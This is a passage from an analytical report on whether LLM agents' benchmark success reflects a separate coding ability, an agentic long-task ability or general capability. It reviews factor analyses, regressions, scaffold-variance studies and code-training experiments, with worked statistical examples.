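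Parallel analysis would have missed an agentic factor, just as it would have missed a coding factor. The variance that the first factor leaves unexplained in the two agentic tests adds up to only 0.30 + 0.33 = 0.63, which is below the threshold for a second component. The correlations between tests would be more informative. If there is only one factor, Terminal-Bench should correlate at 0.834 × 0.818 = 0.68 with τ²-bench and at 0.834 × 0.926 = 0.77 with LiveCodeBench. An agentic factor would raise the correlation with τ²-bench above 0.68, and a coding factor would raise the one with LiveCodeBench above 0.77.

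### Epoch AI's two components

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a table with many more agentic tests. The table came from the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sums up each model's performance in a single number. Epoch AI kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had scores at several reasoning settings, Epoch AI took the highest.

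The table still had gaps, but principal component analysis needs a complete one. Epoch AI filled each gap by averaging the scores on that benchmark of the model's five nearest neighbours, the models with the most similar scores elsewhere, and gave closer neighbours more weight. Before averaging, it converted percentages to logits, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). On this scale a rise from 98% to 99% is almost 18 times as large as one from 50% to 51%, which preserves differences near the top of a test.

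The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark, so it is a general component. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

The table below gives the weights of the most relevant benchmarks. Epoch AI published only the largest weights on each component, so for some benchmarks the table gives a limit based on the last weight listed.

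| Benchmark | What it tests | General component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider polyglot | Programming exercises in six languages | 0.29 | between −0.26 and 0.26 |
| WeirdML | Unusual machine-learning programs | 0.26 | between −0.26 and 0.26 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real code | 0.23 | between −0.26 and 0.26 |
| GSO-Bench | Making software run faster | 0.22 | between −0.26 and 0.26 |
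| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated firm | at most 0.19 | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop tasks | at most 0.19 | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Desktop tasks | at most 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | at most 0.19 | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | at most 0.19 | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a falling ball lands | at most 0.19 | −0.28 |
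| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 0.19 | −0.26 |

A model's score on the second component depends much more on how well it operates a computer over many steps than on how well it solves programming exercises. TheAgentCompany, the two desktop benchmarks and the Factorio environment make up 54% of the component's squared weights. A coding factor should give the most weight to the programming tests, but these are among the main contributors to the general component, where the four in the table make up 25% of the squared weights.

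TheAgentCompany and OSWorld still involve some code, so the component could reflect skill at using code to get things done, which programming exercises may measure poorly.

Some of this component's weights must be negative because it is uncorrelated with the general component, whose weights are all positive. The weight of −0.26 on FrontierMath Tier 4 means that models with high scores on this component do worse on those problems than their other results would suggest. It does not mean that training an agent makes it worse at mathematics.

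The absence of a separate coding component is also weak evidence against a separate coding factor, because parallel analysis keeps only components with a large variance when a table has many benchmarks and few models. With 30 benchmarks and 60 models, for example, the largest component in random data has a variance of up to about (1 + √(30 ÷ 60))² = 2.9, and the second largest is still above 2. A real coding factor with a loading of 0.5 on each of four programming tests would add only 4 × 0.5² = 1 to the variance of its component, which is too little to distinguish it from the random ones.

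Filling the gaps may instead have strengthened the component that did appear. For example, three Claude models might happen to score a few points higher on OSWorld than their general ability predicts, while five others have no OSWorld score. If the nearest neighbours of those five are mostly the three tested models, all eight will end up with much the same advantage. A fair parallel analysis would remove cells from the random tables in the same pattern and fill them by the same method. Complete random tables make the threshold too low, which matters for a component that only just reached it.

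### Claude and the priorities of developers

The analyst showed the second component to a colleague, who recognised it as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, from two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, ranging from the small GPT-4o-mini to the much stronger GPT-5. The component, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", thus captures a difference in the pattern of scores rather than in their overall level.

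Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software. The developer may therefore be a common cause of the scores on all four leading benchmarks. Training its models on programming may also have made them better at desktop work, or the company may have trained them for desktop work separately. Both would produce the same component, but training a model on code would make it better at desktop work only in the first case.

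A component that mainly separates developers also rests on less evidence than the same number of independent models would provide. Models from one company share data, methods and aims, so each new one adds little evidence. If a table has 60 models, ten from each of six developers, and scores on the component correlate at 0.8 within a developer, the usual correction for clustered samples divides 60 by 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, which gives the equivalent of about seven independent models.

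Differences between developers also appear in how agents work. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applied factor analysis to agents' behaviour rather than their benchmark scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked highest on a factor for how much an agent plans, and almost every OpenAI model was below zero. This fits an interpretation of the Claude component as agentic ability, since planning matters in long tasks of any kind. But the trait isn't confined to Claude, since Kimi-K3 is made by Moonshot AI.

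Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) points back towards coding. It uses separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, both derived from the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula, which comes from item response theory, a family of models that estimate ability and difficulty together:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

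C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. If α is 0.1 and C is ten points above D, the predicted score is 73%. For the software index, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's D and α from the general index and re-estimates C from software benchmarks alone. A model with a software index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on software as a typical model with a general index of 160.

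Most generations of Claude models have a higher software index than general index. The Claude component may therefore partly reflect coding ability, although this is not apparent from its largest weights. However, software engineering benchmarks are often agentic, so a high software index can come from programming skill, persistence over many steps, or both.

Claude's weakness in mathematics looks less permanent. The mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general indices, whereas earlier Claude models had larger gaps. If skill at agentic work and skill at mathematics were fundamentally opposed, the gap should have persisted. A more natural explanation is that Anthropic changed what it trained its models to do.

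Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for its "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. If a single ability governed everything, Anthropic's investment in agentic coding should also have made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, and it did not. But the component also groups together desktop work, office tasks and a factory game, which look quite different. Training for one of them may well have helped with the others, in which case abilities would be partly separate and partly shared.

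Epoch AI proposes testing an ability that developers are unlikely to have trained for and checking whether it correlates with the general component. But outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot tell which abilities qualify. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make these abilities seem more independent of the general component than they are.

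A component's meaning can also depend on which models are included. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed results on individual tasks within single benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the second component distinguished agents from 2024 from those from 2025. Given a random agent from each year, it put the two in the right order 97% of the time. In BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming problems, the second component separated models specialised in code from general-purpose ones, but it captured only 3.8% of the variance. Specialised models can thus create a component of their own, as they may have done in Ruan and colleagues' analysis.

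The *ADELE technical blog* makes a similar criticism of factor studies of language models, including Epoch AI's. It attributes their conflicting results to changes in the models tested and to benchmark sets that cover too few kinds of task.

### An index with four abilities

An extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, completed around the start of September 2026, estimates four abilities for each model and includes human test-takers. It uses this formula, where S is the same S-shaped curve as in the single-ability index:

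expected score = f + (1 − f) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θ's are the model's four abilities. The a's are the benchmark's loadings, which cannot be negative, d is its difficulty, and f is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 on a multiple-choice test with four options. The method is Bayesian, so it combines prior assumptions with the data and gives a range of plausible values for each ability.

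Benchmarks of abstract puzzles define one of the four abilities, science and hard mathematics another, and older question-and-answer tests a third. The fourth ability is agentic, and GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro define it most clearly. All three consist of long tasks. SWE-Bench Pro is a software benchmark, while Wang and colleagues class the Remote Labor Index as general digital work. That both define the same ability suggests that task length matters more than programming.

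None of the index's four axes is specific to coding. Its developers did not test specifically for a coding axis, but one could have appeared among the four if programming had been one of the largest differences in the data. However, an agentic axis could also capture a separate coding ability if the data includes many long software tasks and few recent scores on short programming tests.

The model has many unknowns, but only 6% of the possible scores are present, about six for each test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the estimation settled on two different sets of axes. The developers first required human experts to be at least as good as less expert people on every ability, but two solutions remained. All the runs agreed on the axes once the developers also assumed that each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before. Even then, four of the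 ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

An axis that appears only under such assumptions is less certain than one that appears without them. The assumption about model families could also make an axis track when models were released. This could happen with the axis for older question-and-answer tests, because the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have no scores for models released after mid-2024. Agentic benchmarks have the reverse problem if developers run them mostly on recent models. Part of what looks like agentic ability could then be other improvements from the same period.

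There is better evidence that one ability is not enough. The developers left out each score in turn, predicted it from the rest, and summed the log probabilities that the statistical model gave to the true scores. The version with four abilities scored about 1,000 points higher than the version with one (standard error 33) and 191 points higher than a version with three. But the human test-takers contribute to this advantage. People find visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard, while many AI models show the reverse, and a single scale cannot represent both patterns. The improvement therefore does not measure how much current models differ from one another in agentic ability.

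The formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. For example, a benchmark might have a difficulty of 2, loadings of 1.5 on agentic ability and 0.5 on science, and no points for guessing. A model with a value of 1 on both abilities would then have an expected score of 50%, as would a model with 0.5 on agentic ability and 2.5 on science. This is unrealistic for a task that requires both, since knowing more chemistry will not help an agent that cannot write the script it needs.

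The developers also tried multiplying the curves for the separate abilities, so that a low value on any one of them keeps the score low. This would fit the idea that code is a necessary tool, but the estimation did not converge. A mixed version converged only under tight constraints, and it made worse predictions.

### Other ways of grouping benchmarks

Epoch AI's rank correlations do not reveal a distinct group of coding or agentic benchmarks. In its summary, Epoch AI reports median correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, but it swaps the two figures in its description of the method. The summary is more likely to be right, because Epoch AI also describes correlations between categories there as nearly as high as those within them, which would make no sense if the median between categories were the higher one.

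Neither order would be much evidence about agents. The four categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no separate category for agentic benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.73, the median for all pairs, is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.98.

*a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* grouped 27 of Epoch AI's benchmarks by how similarly models performed on them. Three clustering methods agreed on a group containing SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, a test of website building, two tests of professional work (APEX-Agents and GDPval) and a set of chess puzzles. The inclusion of professional work fits an agentic factor better than a coding factor, but the chess puzzles fit neither, since a model only has to find the best move. The analysis suggests that the link is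 reasoning over several steps.

Other results from the same analysis make the group harder to trust. A version of SWE-bench in which agents use only a terminal fell into a different cluster, along with research mathematics, visual puzzles, and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete.

The way the analysis measured distance may explain this. It expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average of all models that took the test, then averaged the differences between models' scores on two tests. Suppose a new model is 1.5 standard deviations above average on a test that many old models took, but average on a test that only new models took. Such differences make the two tests look far apart even if they measure the same ability and rank every model in the same order. The clusters may separate old tests from new ones as much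 as they separate one skill from another.

A more formal approach appears in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which introduced BenchPress, a method for predicting missing scores. BenchPress represents each percentage score, after conversion to a logit, as

logit of score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model offset works like general ability, and the benchmark offset reflects how easy the test is. Each u belongs to a model and each v to a benchmark, so the last two terms let models be strong on different benchmarks.

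These two extra dimensions may not represent coding and agentic ability, or any abilities. The model offset has the same effect on every benchmark, whereas in Epoch AI's index, scores rise more steeply with ability on some benchmarks than on others. If models differed only in general ability but benchmarks had different slopes, one of the extra terms would be needed just to account for those slopes. BenchPress could then produce a second dimension even though models differed in only one ability.

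### Coding ability or long-task ability

The second dimension in these analyses looks more like skill at long computer tasks than like programming ability. Programming exercises help define Epoch AI's general component, while office and desktop tasks weigh most in the second. In the four-ability index, a software benchmark shares an axis with a test of general digital work. But the evidence for this second dimension is modest. Epoch AI's second component was borderline and may largely describe one company's models. The agentic axis needed extra assumptions to become stable.

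A better test would cross the two properties that existing benchmarks tend to combine. It would need several short programming tests, several long software tasks, several long tasks without programming, and several short tests of other subjects. Suppose every test has a loading of 0.8 on general ability, and any further ability it requires adds a loading of 0.4. The explanations then predict these correlations:

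| Pair of tests | Only a coding factor | Only an agentic factor | Coding factor, with code as the tool for all long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming and long software tasks | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Long software tasks and long tasks on other subjects | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Short programming and long tasks on other subjects | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The last row is the most useful for someone building an agent for law or administration. If short programming tests correlate unusually well with long tasks on other subjects, programming skill probably helps agents outside software. In that case, the correlation should fall back to 0.64 when agents do the same tasks with a fixed set of actions and cannot write programs. If it stays at 0.80, the two kinds of test must share something other than the use of code.

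Many of the necessary benchmarks already exist. The matrix used for BenchPress includes short programming tests such as HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, long software tasks such as SWE-Bench Pro, and the airline, retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench. It also includes Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated business for a year over 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is based on the model's final bank balance.

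Existing analyses lack a complete set of scores collected under equal conditions. With a single pair of tests, a study would need about 70 independent models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.80 from one of 0.64. Using several tests of each kind would reduce the noise in the scores, but models from the same developer would still not be independent.

The analysis would have to use the same scaffold for every model or estimate the scaffold's effect. *Agent psychometrics* estimates this effect for coding agents by describing each agent as a combination of a language model and a scaffold. The analysis would also have to correct for release dates, as Krakauer did for question-and-answer benchmarks.

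Controlling for the developer is harder. Subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores would show whether the agentic component still appears among models from the same company. If it disappeared, the component would describe differences between companies. But companies' different training choices are also a main reason why equally able models differ in programming and agentic skill, so the subtraction would remove much of that variation too. The remaining differences would be between, for example, successive Claude models, and a new release usually changes many parts of the training at once.

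## Predicting agent success from other scores

The claim that programming drives agent performance comes from regressions rather than factor analyses, which describe how scores group together. The regressions predict each model's agent score from its scores on ordinary tests, giving each test a weight. Ruan and colleagues fitted two in 2024, mostly to models from 2023, and the programming test HumanEval had the largest weight in both.

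### The regressions behind the claim

Ruan and colleagues started with seven test scores for each model, written as fractions between 0 and 1, and reduced them to three principal components, S₁, S₂ and S₃. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the agent scores. Apart from a small correction for the lowest possible score, the curve is

agent score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

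Least squares gives the three β's and α. Each component is a weighted sum of the seven tests, so x is also a weighted sum of the tests. HumanEval's weight in x, for example, is β₁ times its weight in the first component, plus β₂ times its weight in the second and β₃ times its weight in the third. If γ is the matrix of component weights, the tests' weights in x are βᵀγ.

The agent scores came from AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks, and covered 27 instruction-tuned models, from small open ones such as Vicuna to GPT-4 and Claude 2. For each benchmark, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve without the best tenth of the models, which scored at least ten points higher than the rest. The curve quite accurately predicted the scores of the models left out, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When they left out the best fifth of the AgentBench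 models instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

| Test | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| ARC-C (common sense) | 0.82 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −0.42 | 2.28 |

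Under this formula, a ten-point gain on HumanEval would raise a model's predicted AgentBench score from 30% to 36% if its other scores stayed the same. In practice they seldom do. CodeLlama-34B, which its developer trained specially on code, scored 17 points higher on HumanEval than the general-purpose Llama-2-70B-chat. That adds 0.45 to x, but CodeLlama's lower scores on the five other tests with positive weights subtract 0.40. The formula therefore predicts almost the same AgentBench score for both models.

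### Why the weight on HumanEval is hard to interpret

An accurate prediction for GPT-4 does not show that programming ability caused its success. GPT-4 had the highest scores on nearly every test, so almost any average of those scores would have ranked it first, even if only general ability mattered.

The weights are unstable. MMLU has the second-largest weight for AgentBench and practically none for AgentBoard, while GSM8K's weight is slightly negative for AgentBench and strongly positive for AgentBoard. Taken literally, the negative weight means that better arithmetic makes an agent worse. Such results are common when predictors correlate strongly. If two tests correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each one's weight is 2.3 times as large as if they were uncorrelated, because weight can shift from one to the other with little loss of accuracy.

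Using principal components, which are uncorrelated, only moves this uncertainty into the third and smallest component, on which the models hardly differ. The squared weights of the seven tests add up to β₁² + β₂² + β₃², and the third component supplies 57% of this sum for AgentBench and 8% for AgentBoard. Yet Ruan and colleagues found that two or three components gave the best predictions of agent scores, so it isn't clear that a third is needed. Without it, HumanEval's weight would probably change, but it could still be large because the second component also emphasises programming.

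HumanEval also gets a large weight because its scores vary widely. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the tests before extracting components, so the tests with the widest spread dominate. Among their instruction-tuned models, HumanEval scores ranged from 0% to 90%, but Winogrande scores only from 61% to 88%. Suppose two tests measure general ability perfectly, but one has a standard deviation of 25 points and the other of 8. The first component gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.30, and the regression keeps that ratio. The first test then looks three times as important as the second, although they contain the same information.

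Much of the variation in HumanEval scores was between commercial and open models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, led Llama-2-70B-chat by 7 points on MMLU but by 46 on HumanEval. If commercial developers had also done more to train their models to follow instructions over a long conversation, HumanEval's weight as a predictor of agent success would have included part of the benefit of that training.

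AgentBench includes tasks in which the agent types shell commands, queries a database or searches a knowledge graph. A coding test should predict success on these tasks whether or not programming helps agents in general.

### Newer models

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked their predictions on 20 newer models. Those checks covered question-and-answer tasks, such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, but not agent tasks.

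*PACE* (Song, Sutawika et al., 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on recent models. It covers 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, all tested in the same OpenHands scaffold on four agentic benchmarks. Three are made up of software tasks: SWE-bench Verified, a version of it with images, and SWT-Bench, in which the agent writes tests that expose a bug. The fourth, GAIA, tests general-purpose assistants.

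Song and colleagues predicted scores on agentic benchmarks from individual items in 19 question-and-answer benchmarks, rather than from whole tests. For each agentic benchmark, they chose the 100 most informative items, fitted a regression, and predicted the score of a model they had left out. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, and the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error (2.1 points), but small errors are easy to achieve when models have similar scores, and its rank correlation was the lowest (0.67).

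Few of the chosen items test programming. Coding items make up 16% of the pool, so a random selection of 100 would contain about 16. The selection for SWE-bench Verified contains 7, the one for GAIA 3, and the one for the version of SWE-bench with images 22. Song and colleagues say the number for SWE-bench Verified is low because most of the 14 models can already do the coding items, so these items no longer separate strong models from weak ones.

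Fixing software still requires programming, but a regression can give weight to a test only if models' scores on it differ. HumanEval scores varied widely in 2023 but would barely distinguish the leading models of 2026.

The items that took the place of coding are weak evidence about what agents need. SWE-bench Verified contains no pictures, but 65 of the 100 items selected to predict its scores test image understanding. Chance probably played a large part, because the method had 13 models to learn from and almost 60,000 items to choose from. An item that seven of the models get right and six get wrong has a 1 in 858 chance of perfectly separating the better agents from the worse ones, in one direction or the other, even if it has nothing to do with agents. The predictions remain valid, because Song and colleagues repeated the selection each time without the model they were predicting.

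*APTBench* found weak, mostly negative correlations between question-and-answer tests and agentic benchmarks, although the narrow range of scores makes these correlations imprecise. For example, the base version of DeepSeek-V3 did badly on EvalPlus, which extends HumanEval and another set of short programming problems, but the instruction-tuned version did very well as a customer service agent.

*APTBench* builds questions from records of agents at work. Some show a half-finished task and ask for the best next step, and others ask which statements in a report are supported by a web page. One set of questions is about software and the other is about web research. Scores on both sets correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores than EvalPlus scores did. If questions about web research predict success at fixing software, the shared ability is more likely to be planning or using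 feedback than programming.

Training could also produce this pattern. Qwen3-4B beat SmolLM3-3B, a model of similar size, by 59% on the software questions and 49% on the research questions. *APTBench* attributes such gaps mainly to whether the developer adapted the training data to agent tasks. A developer who adds examples of both software and research work would raise both scores, even if neither skill helped with the other.

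### Predictors that leave out programming

If programming had a large effect of its own on agents, predictions that ignore it should do noticeably worse. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made such predictions from two general measures of ability: the first principal component of a model's benchmark scores, and its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. A model's rating rises when people prefer its answers.

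Pimpale and colleagues compared the two measures using 38 models and six question-and-answer benchmarks, none of which tested programming. They fitted curves to data from older models and used them to predict the scores of newer ones, each time calculating the component without the benchmark being predicted.

| Predictor | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 6.8 points |
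| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 points |
| Computing power used in training | 10.2 points |
| Release date | 14.6 points |

Forecasting the scores of future models takes an extra step, because nobody has tested them yet. Pimpale and colleagues first predicted the ability measure from the release date with a straight line, then predicted the benchmark score from that measure with the curve. For leading models, the errors were 8.2 points with the component and 9.5 with the Arena rating. They chose the rating for their agent forecasts because it was available for almost all leading models.

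They forecast scores on three agentic benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) and RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, on which a score of 1 matches human experts). They made one set of forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold and another for agents with the best scaffolds in public use.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple scaffold | Forecast for January 2026, best scaffolds |
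|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

On SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were too high for the best scaffolds and seem to have been too low for a simple one. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed the public leaderboard up to September 2026, by which time the best run had reached 79.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 69.6% in mini-swe-agent, the leaderboard's reference scaffold. Neither comparison is exact, because teams choose which runs to submit and mini-swe-agent is not the scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used. Their curve also assumed that scores could approach 100%, but OpenAI later found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems.

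The Arena rating thus roughly predicted success at software work without any coding test. But the errors of 8 and 16 points are large enough that programming ability could still have a separate effect. To test this, an analyst would have to add a coding test to the same forecast and see whether the errors shrink.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, took a different approach and proposed three simpler abilities that long tasks depend on: persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They wrote programs that generate simple tasks to test each one. Scores on a test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One of the tests takes about ten steps, yet its results correlated strongly with those of tests that take hundreds.

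If the correlation of 0.95 were accurate, adaptability would account for 90% of the variance in SWE-bench scores, leaving at most 10% for any programming skill unrelated to it. But Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their predictions have large error bars. With eight models, for instance, an observed correlation of 0.95 is compatible with true values from 0.74 to 0.99. The highest of several correlations also tends to be an overestimate.

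General ability could explain agent success's links with both adaptability and HumanEval. A fair comparison would put an adaptability test, a coding test and a measure of general ability into the same regression.

### How much depends on the scaffold

All these predictions are based on properties of the model, but an agent's success also depends on its scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it. The model's HumanEval score is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain any of this difference.

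Two studies of coding agents use item response theory to separate the contributions of model and scaffold. In *Agent psychometrics*, the probability that an agent completes a task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)))

The method can separate the model's ability from the scaffold's if the same model appears in several scaffolds and the same scaffold runs several models. Bulut adds a term for the pairing of model and scaffold, because a scaffold may suit one model better than another. The analysis then divides the variance in agents' ability among the model, the scaffold and their pairing.

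| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs with overlapping models and scaffolds | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The figures for all runs of SWE-bench Verified are unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If such a model does well, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the model or the scaffold is responsible. The 35 overlapping runs avoid this problem but include only ten models, so the model's true share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has far more overlap, and its range is 82% to 93%.

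These shares limit how well any score for the model alone can predict an agent's ability. With a share of 81%, even a perfect measure of the model's contribution would correlate with the agent's ability at only √0.81 = 0.90. If a coding test correlates with the model's contribution at 0.84, it correlates with the agent's ability at 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.76 and accounts for 57% of the variance. This assumes that coding scores are unrelated to the quality of the scaffold. But a company with a strong coding model may also build a good scaffold for it, which would make the coding score look more important than it is.

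Scaffolds matter more when the models are similar. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the variances of the model, scaffold and pairing terms are 2.40, 0.22 and 0.10. If the models' abilities were only half as spread out, the model variance would fall to 0.60, and its share of the total of the three would fall from 88% to 65%. Someone choosing among a few leading models is probably comparing models with similarly close abilities.

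The studies disagree about whether it matters which model is paired with which scaffold. *Agent psychometrics* adds the abilities of model and scaffold, and on SWE-bench Verified this predicted the results of new combinations nearly as well as a statistical model fitted to those results. Bulut found that addition fits closely but not exactly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold built by the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others. *Agent psychometrics* warns that the effect of pairing may grow if developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds.

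Bulut's predictions missed the actual score by 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when the model and scaffold were familiar but their combination was new. If either the model or the scaffold was new, the error rose to about 11 points on both benchmarks. A developer who knows only a new model's coding score is in a similar position, with no agent results for that model.

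Neither study separates programming from the model's other abilities. The model's share of 81% or 88% covers everything that makes it better at these tasks, including general ability, programming and persistence. The benchmarks consist of software and terminal work, so the shares may be quite different for agents in law or administration.

### What a test of mediation would need

None of these studies tests whether general ability improves agents by improving their programming (mediation). Such a test would need a measure of general ability that includes no programming and combines many tests to be precise enough. Ruan and colleagues' first component includes HumanEval, so controlling for it would also control for some of the coding skill whose effect is being tested.

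Measuring coding skill would require several short tests that are still hard enough to separate current models. The agent tasks should include plenty of work outside software, scored separately. Running each model in the same scaffold with and without permission to write programs would show how much of any effect comes from using code as a tool.

The number of models a study needs depends on the size of the effect. If coding skill and agent success correlate at 0.5 among models of equal general ability, a study would need about 30 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting the link. For a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 195. These figures assume perfect measurement, and models from the same developer do not count as independent. To estimate the uncertainty, the analyst should resample whole developers rather than single models and, for each resample, multiply the path coefficient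 from general ability to coding by the one from coding to agent success.

Even a large sample would not rule out a common cause of coding and agent success, such as training on agent tasks, but an analyst can calculate how strong that cause would have to be. If the correlation between coding and agent success is 0.5 among models of equal general ability, a hidden factor that correlates at 0.71 with both would explain all of it, since 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. For a correlation of 0.2, a factor that correlates at 0.45 with both would be enough. Developers could measure training on agent tasks directly, because they know how much agent data went into each model.

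A developer could avoid the problem by training two copies of one model, identical except that one gets extra programming exercises and neither gets any agent data. But practice with code might also improve general reasoning, and that might be what helps the agent. The experiment would therefore also need to test reasoning without code, to check whether only programming had improved.

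## Training experiments that change coding skill or agent skill

In a training experiment, researchers train a model further on code and compare it with the original. This removes most of the differences that confuse comparisons between existing models, such as size, developer and practice at agent tasks.

A training experiment can estimate path b, the effect of coding skill on agent success. If extra training raises coding skill by 0.5 standard deviations and changes nothing else, agent success should rise by 0.5b. If it rises by 0.2, b is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

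It is hard to change coding skill alone, though, because a model that practises fixing software also practises calling tools, reading long outputs and checking its own work. If those habits raised agent success by 0.2 and coding skill contributed nothing, the same calculation would still give 0.4 for b, although the true value would be zero. Experimenters could control for this by giving a second copy of the model an equal amount of practice without code, but they have seldom done so.

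### Code in the training data

Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on code, so comparing the two is close to an experiment. AgentBench made this comparison in 2023 and found that CodeLlama was better at web shopping but worse at a card game. In 2024, AgentBoard reported that training on code helped with tool use and games. The two results disagree about games, and the models in such pairs also differ in how their developers trained them to follow instructions.

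Later controlled experiments tested reasoning rather than agents. For the 2024 study *To Code, or Not To Code?*, researchers at Cohere trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text and code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% relative to training on text alone. Any benefit to agents may therefore come from improved general ability, without a separate coding factor.

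*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on code with damaged structure to models fine-tuned on code with damaged meaning. Damaging the structure generally hurt more, and pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code. The benefit for reasoning seems to come more from practice with orderly procedures than from knowledge of a programming language.

### Short exercises and large code bases

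Practice at writing programs does not necessarily make a better software agent. Xie, Liu and colleagues (*HYBRID-GYM*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a model built for code, on records of stronger models completing four kinds of task in real code bases. In three of them, the agent finds the function that matches a description, the file behind a reported bug, or everything a given function calls, and leaves a comment there without writing any working code. In the fourth, it rewrites a function whose body is missing. The three search tasks supplied 3,918 of the 4,470 records (88%).

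After this training, the larger version of the model solved 32.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 25.4 points. It also gained 7.9 points on SWT-Bench Verified and 5.1 on Commit-0 Lite, in which the agent writes a software library. When Xie and colleagues instead trained on short, self-contained programs like those in HumanEval, the training did not transfer effectively.

The coding agent improved a great deal from practice at finding things in a large code base and editing the right file, but little from practice at writing code. This is partly because Qwen2.5-Coder had already trained heavily on code, so more coding exercises had less to add. A model that was good at searching but weak at writing code might show the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Coder was also imitating Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other stronger agents, and it may have picked up their general working habits along with the search skills.

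Even within software, an agent that improves at one task does not necessarily improve at others. Xie and colleagues cite evidence that agents trained to fix reported bugs do not reliably get better at writing tests or libraries.

### From coding tasks to other work

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) makes the broadest claim that training on software tasks helps agents on other kinds of tasks. Xiaomi trained the model in about 120,000 environments using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores. The model improved on two versions of SWE-bench and, according to Xiaomi, also at other agentic tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

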